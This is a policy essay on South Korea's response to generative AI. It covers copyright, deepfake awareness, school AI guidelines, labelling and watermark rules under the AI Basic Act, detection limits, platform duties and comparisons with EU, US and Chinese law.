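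In their explanation, the authors doubt that collecting such material automatically from websites is lawful, but concede that the company may refuse the request by citing fair use under Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act. They say the view that the law already permits data mining is influential. A bill then before the National Assembly would have explicitly exempted data mining, on the ground that the fair-use clause alone was not enough. Even if a work is removed from the data, this affects only future training and does not remove the work's influence on an existing model.

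The technology trade group CCIA (2024) argued for fair use in a reply to the Korea Copyright Commission. It said that training extracts facts, patterns and trends, which copyright does not protect, and that the public never sees the copies, so they cannot replace the originals in the market. It added that a single work usually has little influence on a large model. Part of its support came from American scholarship on American law, which carries less weight in a Korean court.

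The argument about the market is strong if only the training copies matter, but rights holders are more worried about what the model produces. The photo agency Getty Images, which sued Stability AI in 2023, complained that the company had copied more than 12 million photographs and was competing with Getty's own service. A customer who generates a picture may no longer buy one, even though nobody outside the company saw the training copies. Korean courts would have to decide whether to count the market effect of the generated pictures or only that of the training copies.

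Lawmakers could settle the matter first. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Industry and Copyright Holders at Odds* (2026) describes a two-hour public meeting on 15 January 2026, at which rights holders asked for fair compensation and the industry warned that Korea would miss its best opportunity if it delayed. The government planned to revise the Copyright Act by the second quarter of that year. *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델* (염, 2026), which a law journal accepted that May, still describes a structural gap in how creators are paid. It criticises one-off compensation and proposes adding a charge, similar to a tax, on what AI models produce. The charge would remove the need to trace each picture to its sources, but somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money.

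### Is awareness more important than law?

In February 2024, two months after the guidebook's publication, Jeon told The Korea Times that public awareness matters more than laws. Jeon said people should realise that any image or video on the internet could be fabricated, and should not take it at face value. Experts told the newspaper that existing laws could not stop people from making deepfakes. In the guidebook's introduction, the authors argue that prevention depends on users who understand the risks, because legal measures and help for victims mostly come after the harm. Under the national ethics principles of August 2026, users as well as developers are expected to take part in responsible use, as 정 (2026) reports in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*.

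Other people can do more in advance than this reasoning suggests. The guidebook describes banks whose systems automatically halt a transaction when they find a phishing app on a customer's phone. This protects customers even after a caller has fooled them, and a law could require every bank to do it. Laws also give teachers something definite to teach, such as that possessing a sexual deepfake is a crime. Jeon's position in the December 2026 interview with Pressian, with law as a backstop to guidelines, allows for this.

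Doubt does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake. Lessons for people who might make or share one could help more, although they can't remove an image that is already circulating. The guidebook is more useful here than Jeon's remark to the newspaper, because seven of the ten questions in its closing checklist concern the user's own conduct, such as whether they have used images or audio that could violate another person's rights. The other three concern hatred, bias or error in the AI's output.

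### Doubting, spotting and checking

Awareness is a limited defence against other deepfakes because people struggle to learn to spot them. Even in 2023, the guidebook said that ordinary people find good AI images hard to tell from real ones. Its main example is a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023. Experts noticed that the fences in front of the building merged into one another, but by then the Russian state outlet RT had shared the story and the S&P 500 share index had dipped by about 0.3 per cent. Teaching people to look for such flaws would not have helped for long anyway, because image generators have improved so much since.

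People can check a suspicious message even if they can't spot a fake. The guidebook warns that three seconds of recorded speech may be enough to clone a voice, and advises anyone who receives an urgent request for money from a relative to contact that relative again before paying. This works however good the clone is, as long as the person uses a number they already know. Readers could have checked the Pentagon picture in a similar way, by waiting for local reporters to confirm the explosion, though waiting does not help when a fake appears on the eve of an election.

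General distrust also does harm. If everyone believes that any video could be fake, a politician caught on camera can dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter sees 95 genuine political clips and five forged ones, and believes 80 per cent of the genuine clips and 60 per cent of the forged ones, which is 76 genuine clips and three fakes. A lesson that lowers belief in every clip by 20 percentage points would reduce those totals to 57 and two, so the voter would avoid one false belief but lose 19 true ones. That might still be worthwhile if the one fake was very damaging, but usually it would not be.

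Jeon called for critical thinking and media literacy, not for disbelieving everything. Refusing to take a video at face value can simply mean waiting for confirmation. The objection therefore applies mainly to a cruder lesson people might take from the slogan, that they should believe nothing. Teachers can reduce that risk by showing pupils how to confirm that a recording is real as well as how to expose a fake.

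### What schools teach

The Jeonbuk AI literacy guideline comes fairly close to this. The provincial education office drew it up with the IAAE, through a committee of three internal and six outside members, and schools began to use it on 1 September 2026. According to inews24's *전북교육청, 전국 최초 'AI 교육' 가이드라인 제정* (2026), the guideline's 20 articles set out what pupils, parents, teachers, schools and the education office should each do. Pupils should check AI answers for hallucination and bias against official sources, which is better advice than telling them to ask a second model. They should state which AI service they used in an assignment, for what purpose and to what extent. They should not synthesise anyone's face or voice without permission.

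Teachers may use AI to plan lessons but must make the final decisions themselves. They should not use it to write the descriptive comments in a pupil's school record, because these comments can affect the pupil's future and the pupil would find it hard to discover a hallucination in them.

The guideline has no legal force, and each school can adapt it. This flexibility suits a technology that changes every few months, and the office plans to review the text at least once a year. It suits homework less well, because a pupil who honestly declares the use of AI may lose marks to one who hides it. Many pupils are probably tempted to hide it. *오픈AI “유럽 중고생 80% AI로 숙제”…韓도 '공교육 AI 활용 기준' 실효성 높여야* (조, 2026) reports a survey, published by OpenAI, of about 5,000 European students aged 13 to 19, in which 79 per cent used AI for homework or assignments. It also relays calls for Korea to give standards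 for AI in schools a legal basis.

A national programme is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity had just begun studying how pupils and teachers use AI, and aimed to produce an ethics guideline for the existing school curriculum by the end of the year. 송 links the programme to the rise in online sexual crime of all kinds, for which police caught 48 per cent more suspects in the year to October 2025 than in the year before. However, the foundation said the guideline would concentrate on matters such as the exposure of personal information. A pupil who guards his own data may still misuse a classmate's photograph, so the lessons will also need to cover consent.

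Written rules also depend on teachers who understand them. In November 2026 the Jeonbuk office sent every school in the province a handbook explaining its guideline, as 아시아뉴스통신 reported in *전북교육청, AI 리터러시 교육 가이드라인 현장 적용 돕는다* (2026). From March 2027 it plans to train all teachers, in groups of about 20, starting with a unit on when to use AI and when not to. The office will measure teachers' skills before and after each course, according to inews24's *전북교육청, 모든 교원 'AI 교육역량' 높인다* (2026).

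Measuring skills is better than counting certificates, but the announced plan mentions no comparison with teachers who have not yet taken the course. Without one, the office cannot tell whether any improvement came from the training or from another few months of using AI. Since the province will train its teachers in stages, it could easily make that comparison by choosing the first group by lottery. A similar trial with pupils would have to include genuine recordings as well as fakes, because pupils who had learned to call everything fake would get full marks on a test with only fakes.

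## Labels, platform duties and penalties

### Guidelines first, then law

In the December 2026 interview with Pressian, Jeon puts discussion first among the remedies for AI harm, because AI affects every country at once and nobody can deal with it alone. Guidelines come next, by which Jeon means published standards that carry no penalty. Law follows, for crimes and for whatever guidelines cannot prevent.

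Jeon expects guidelines to make people think about risks in advance, help companies improve their products and warn users. These effects depend on readers who want to behave well, whereas someone who deliberately forges a video already intends to deceive people. Guidelines on deepfakes can therefore mainly influence careless users and the companies that make the tools or distribute the results.

South Korea already has national guidelines. The ethics principles of August 2026 consist of three values and seven principles, one of which is transparency. They have no legal force, although the government drew them up under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, as 정 reports. Companies were still wary, and Cho (2026) explains in *AI Ethics and the 'Free Lunch'* that the principles could become self-assessment checklists and influence later changes to the law. Jeon's sequence should work roughly this way,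 but it is slow. Earlier national standards, from 2020, were already more than three years old when the Telegram cases came to light. Starting with guidelines suits a new product such as smart glasses better than a harm of which police already record hundreds of cases.

Once laws are introduced, Jeon wants them to be severe. One example Jeon gives is raising the ban for using AI to cheat in the university entrance exam from the present one year to ten.

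Jeon also wants a national AI ethics committee under the Prime Minister's office to coordinate all this. An official of the existing National AI Strategy Committee has complained that a victim of AI abuse may have to deal with the police, the content regulator, two ministries and the financial regulator, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대 디지털 신뢰 회복하려면* (2026). But ministries are already drafting a joint plan under that committee's programme. An ethics committee would have one advantage over the existing committee, since it would not also have to promote the AI industry. It would need powers beyond holding meetings to add much.

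Jeon cites China's labelling rule as an example for Korea, but there seems to be no record of any earlier statement by Jeon on labels or watermarks, or of any call for duties on social networks. Those proposals have come from lawyers, regulators and President Lee Jae-myung.

### Four ways to identify a fake

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a logo in the corner of a video. It needs no special software, but anyone can crop it out.

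A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the image or sound itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, makes changes that people hardly notice but Google's detector can read. Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with it, and opened the detector to users worldwide in October 2026. ZDNet Korea's *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'* (2026) reports that independent testers could still erase the mark by cropping and compressing a file in certain ways. The mark is good evidence that AI made the content, but a more basic limit is that only participating models add it, so its absence is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

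Text can carry a watermark too. 박 (2026) explains in *오픈AI, 앤트로픽 이어 AI 생성 텍스트에 워터마크…EU 먼저* that OpenAI's system, TextGrain, slightly shifts the model's choice of words to create a statistical pattern. Anthropic announced marks for Claude's text and files in August 2026 and designed them to survive copying and light editing. A thorough rewrite would presumably destroy either signal by replacing the words that carry it.

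A provenance record is a history of how someone made and changed a file. Under the C2PA standard, software creates this record with a cryptographic signature that lets others check it. A screenshot does not keep the record, so a picture without one is not necessarily fake. A person in a video with a valid record may still be lying. These records may be most useful for genuine material. Cameras that sign a recording at the moment of capture are already on sale, and they could help rebut a politician who dismisses a real video as a deepfake.

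Detection means judging whether something is fake from the content alone. It is the only one of the four methods that needs no cooperation from whoever made the fake, which matters because people can run openly available models that add no mark. But detection is unreliable, according to a review of 50 detection methods on ten datasets that researchers in Ireland published in June 2026. Performance fell by 10 to 20 per cent on data unlike the training material, and attackers who knew how an undefended detector worked could fool it in 81 to 96 per cent of attempts.

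Results for Korean speech are worse. Han Jong-gi, a professor at Sejong University, told ZDNet Korea that accuracy fell to between 35 and 53 per cent on noisy Korean recordings. One method that relied on an English-only speech recogniser classified 93 per cent of genuine voices as fake.

Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many videos on a large platform, because most uploads are genuine. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploads are deepfakes and that the detector correctly classifies 90 per cent of the deepfakes and 90 per cent of the genuine videos. It would catch 90 deepfakes but also flag 990 genuine videos, or eleven for every deepfake caught. A platform could reasonably use such a tool to choose videos for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

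Watermarks can also mislead detectors. A study presented in September 2026 examined detectors trained on recordings in which only the synthetic voices had watermarks. The detectors had learned to recognise the watermark instead of signs of forgery. In a controlled test, their equal error rate (the error rate when the share of real voices flagged as fake equals the share of fake voices missed) rose from 16 to 75 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. A forger could exploit this by adding a watermark to a genuine recording to discredit it. Retraining with watermarks on both kinds of voice reduced the problem.

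### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act relies mainly on the first two methods. Its transparency duty, in Article 31, applies to companies that develop AI and offer it to others, such as OpenAI, and to companies that build services on someone else's model. It covers foreign companies whose conduct affects the Korean market or Korean users. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업*, sets out three requirements:

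- The company must tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on generative AI. A line in the terms of use is enough.
- It must mark the output as AI-made. It may use a visible or audible label, or a machine-readable mark together with at least one notice to the user.
- If the output is hard to tell from reality, the company must make its origin clear to the user, with regard to the age and circumstances of the likely audience.

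Under the science ministry's guidelines, an on-screen notice is enough inside a service, but a file that users can download or share must carry its own mark. An invisible mark is not enough for a deepfake video, which should normally show a logo throughout the AI-made part. But makers of artistic and creative works may use a less intrusive notice, even an invisible one, to avoid spoiling the work.

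The duty to label falls on AI companies rather than users. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and posts it on YouTube counts as a user and has no duty to label it. A film studio that buys software to make an actor look younger has no duty either, but the company that supplies the software does.

Many companies are unsure what the duty means for them. By September 2026 the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries about the Act, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Part of the difficulty, according to the issue paper *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (Startup Alliance, 2026), is that AI often edits, assists or converts instead of creating something from scratch, and it isn't obvious how much of that should trigger a label. The paper warns that companies may comply in form without preventing much harm.

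The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company can be fined directly for failing to give the advance notice. If the output lacks a label, the ministry must first order the company to correct this, and can fine it only if it disobeys. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

### From the AI service to Telegram

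Suppose someone uses a commercial AI service to make a realistic video of a bank's head announcing that withdrawals will stop. The service must put a visible label on the video. If the person instead runs an openly available model on a home computer, there may be no company that can add one.

The person then crops out the logo and posts the video. The AI Basic Act has no penalty for this, because its duties apply only to AI companies. Other laws may apply if the video defames the banker or is part of a fraud, but the police would first have to find the person who posted it. A bill to make people label the AI content they post was before the National Assembly in February 2026, according to Shin & Kim.

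The third step is the social network. Park Ji-yeon, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that neither social networks nor streaming services have a clear duty to keep a label in place, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (2026). A network might accidentally remove an invisible mark when it compresses an upload. K.S. Park, a law professor at Korea University, describes platforms' duties over illegal content in a chapter of a report edited by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025). Platforms must take down illegal material when a rights holder notifies them, and the content regulator can request removal or blocking. Both procedures usually begin after people have seen the video.

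Some companies do more than the law requires. 이 and 오 (2025) report in *딥페이크 기반 허위정보 대응 정책 비교 연구* that Naver runs an automatic image filter around the clock and that Kakao permanently bans users from its messaging service for distributing deceptive deepfakes. Jeon's guidelines are supposed to encourage this kind of voluntary conduct.

Finally, a viewer forwards the video to a Telegram group. The Act applies abroad, but that does not help here because Telegram only carries the video. A science ministry official admitted in August 2024 that Telegram was hard to reach even when the authorities knew of a violation, since it had no servers in Korea (Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*). The company has sometimes cooperated, as it did that September, but Korean officials cannot count on this in an emergency.

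The members of the group therefore see a video with no label, even if the AI company obeyed the law. They may also trust it more than they would have before, because people who are used to seeing labels on AI content may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. On 16 July 2026, President Lee similarly warned that people could accept an unlabelled deepfake as proof. He noted that distributors who remove labels escape regulation, and called for rules on distribution as well as production (Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports* (2026)).

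### Does Korea regulate less?

In its introduction to the interview, Pressian attributes two claims to Jeon: that Korea has practically no AI regulation compared with the United States and China, and that the penalties in the AI Basic Act are very light compared with those of the EU and others. The table below lists the main rules on AI-made content. Where it gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher amount is the limit for large companies.

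| Law | Main duty | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI companies label output | 30 million won |
| EU, AI Act | AI companies mark output; professional users disclose deepfakes | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Very large platforms assess and reduce risks, including from deepfakes | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Platforms remove illegal content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
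| US, Take It Down Act | Platforms remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request | Civil penalty for each violation |
| China, labelling measures of 2025 | AI companies label output; platforms check uploads and add notices | None of their own; other laws apply |

Jeon is right about the size of the fines. For a company with a turnover of 1 trillion won, the EU's maximum for a labelling breach would be 30 billion won, a thousand times the Korean one. The companies' behaviour also gives Jeon some support. The Korean duty began in January 2026, yet OpenAI introduced its text watermark in the EU first and said it was responding to the EU's rules. ZDNet Korea's *앤트로픽, AI 생성물에 '투명' 워터마크 심는다* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cited the EU's AI Act. The fines are not the only possible reason, because the EU is also a much larger market and its law requires machine-readable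 marks, whereas Korea usually accepts a visible label instead.

The comparison with the United States is weaker, because Korea's Act goes further on labeling. No US federal law requires AI companies in general to label their output. Some states have tried to do more, with mixed success. California passed a law in 2024 that would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content, but a federal judge struck it down in 2025. The United States is stricter in one respect, since it gives platforms a fixed deadline for removing intimate images.

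China regulates more than Korea in this area. Chinese platforms must check uploaded files for hidden marks and tell viewers when they find one. If a file has no mark but the platform detects signs of AI, it must describe the content as suspected AI output. The measures also forbid people from maliciously deleting or altering labels. These rules address the second and third steps in the bank video example, where Korean law has gaps.

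Korea punishes election and sexual deepfakes as crimes, so Jeon's complaint that it has practically no regulation is an exaggeration. The complaint would be more accurate if it were about companies alone, because Korea is lenient with them but strict with the individuals who use their services to make and share deepfakes.

Larger fines would give companies a stronger reason to make labels hard to remove, but they would do little for the viewers of the bank video, because the AI company had already met its duty. A fine of any size has no effect on posters or platforms that the law does not cover, so extending the duty to them seems more urgent than raising the penalty.

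### Was China first?

Jeon says that China was the first country to put a compulsory labelling system for deepfakes into effect. (Jeon calls it a watermark system, as Koreans often do even when the mark is visible.) The claim is broadly correct. Since January 2023, China's rules on "deep synthesis" have required conspicuous labels on content that might mislead the public. Korea's Act took effect three years later, and the EU's labelling duty more than three and a half years later.

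Some narrower rules took effect earlier, on 1 January 2020. China began requiring labels on deepfakes in online audio and video services, and a California law began restricting deceptive videos of candidates in the 60 days before an election, unless the videos disclosed the manipulation. China's claim to be first is therefore strongest for a general duty. Being first is little evidence that the labels work, and the Chinese system operates alongside controls on political speech. Jeon acknowledges that China also has rules to prevent criticism of the government, but does not discuss how Korea could adopt the labels without moving towards such controls.

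### Deception or technique?

The lawyer 윤, who wants the law to target deception instead of deepfakes, points to a rule on food advertising. The rule makes it a crime to advertise a health supplement with a recommendation from an AI-made doctor, but it does not cover the same recommendation from a real doctor. Either may mislead a consumer just as badly. He would base laws on the risk that people will mistake something for reality, assess their effects before passing them and check afterwards whether they had discouraged legitimate expression.

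Jeon's position partly answers this objection. Covert filming and sexual deepfakes are wrong because they harm people, and Jeon would leave most other uses of AI to guidelines. But Jeon welcomed the election ban, which applies to realistic AI content even if it shows real events. Jeon does not appear to have said whether people should be punished for such content.

There is good reason to treat labels differently from bans, because an AI service can label every video it makes without knowing whether a user will deceive anyone with it. A law against deception usually takes effect after somebody has been deceived, so labels fit Jeon's emphasis on prevention better. Even 윤 sees some value in requiring labels, because they give voters information, and objects mainly to banning truthful content.

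### The cost to free expression

K.S. Park argues that AI now does part of people's thinking and deciding, and that the state may burden this activity only in proportion to the danger it creates. He thinks the AI Basic Act is meant to strike this balance but does not always do so. Open Net (2025) reports that he made a similar complaint about the EU's law at a conference in October 2025. He also doubts that the bans on election and sexual deepfakes are proportionate, since neither requires the content to be false.

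This last point is stronger for political satire than for sexual deepfakes, which are wrong because the person depicted did not consent. A logo that stays on screen throughout a comic video may weaken the joke, though the Act's exception for creative work should help. Making platforms liable for content they fail to identify is a greater danger. Park says that the existing takedown system has already removed many lawful posts. A platform that faced a large fine for every missed deepfake would have good reason to remove anything doubtful, and current detectors would produce many false alarms.

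Experts at a government forum in September 2024 made a more moderate version of this argument. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake, Victims Unable to Restore Daily Life*, Gachon University professor Choi Kyung-jin called for rules aimed precisely at serious harm and for conditions in which platforms would regulate themselves. Jeon's preference for guidelines is close to Choi's position, but Jeon's complaint about weak penalties points toward stricter law. Jeon does not say how the law should protect satirists or people whom a detector wrongly accuses.

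### A separate law for platforms

Park Ji-yeon thinks the duty to preserve labels should have its own law, because one company adds a label and another must keep it. The AI Basic Act was written for businesses that supply AI, and a social network may carry a deepfake without supplying any AI. In 2024, the communications regulator planned to have platforms develop technology to mark AI content when users uploaded it. Some participants at that year's forum also wanted a ban on damaging or evading watermarks.

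A law could start with a narrow duty for platforms to keep any label, watermark or provenance record that arrives with a file and show viewers what it indicates. Platforms would not have to decide whether the content was true or guess the origin of an unmarked file. This would do little about openly available models or Telegram, but it would stop large platforms from removing or hiding the marks added by AI companies that obey the law. It would also burden speech far less than a duty to find every deepfake.

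The science ministry planned a public hearing in December 2026 on changes to the AI Basic Act, after a study group had met 49 times. The changes centre on who must obey the Act, so the hearing is an obvious place to settle whether platforms need a separate law. Jeon is not known to have taken a public position on this question. A narrow duty would fit Jeon's order of remedies, since Korea has had voluntary standards for six years and labels can still disappear between the AI service and the viewer.
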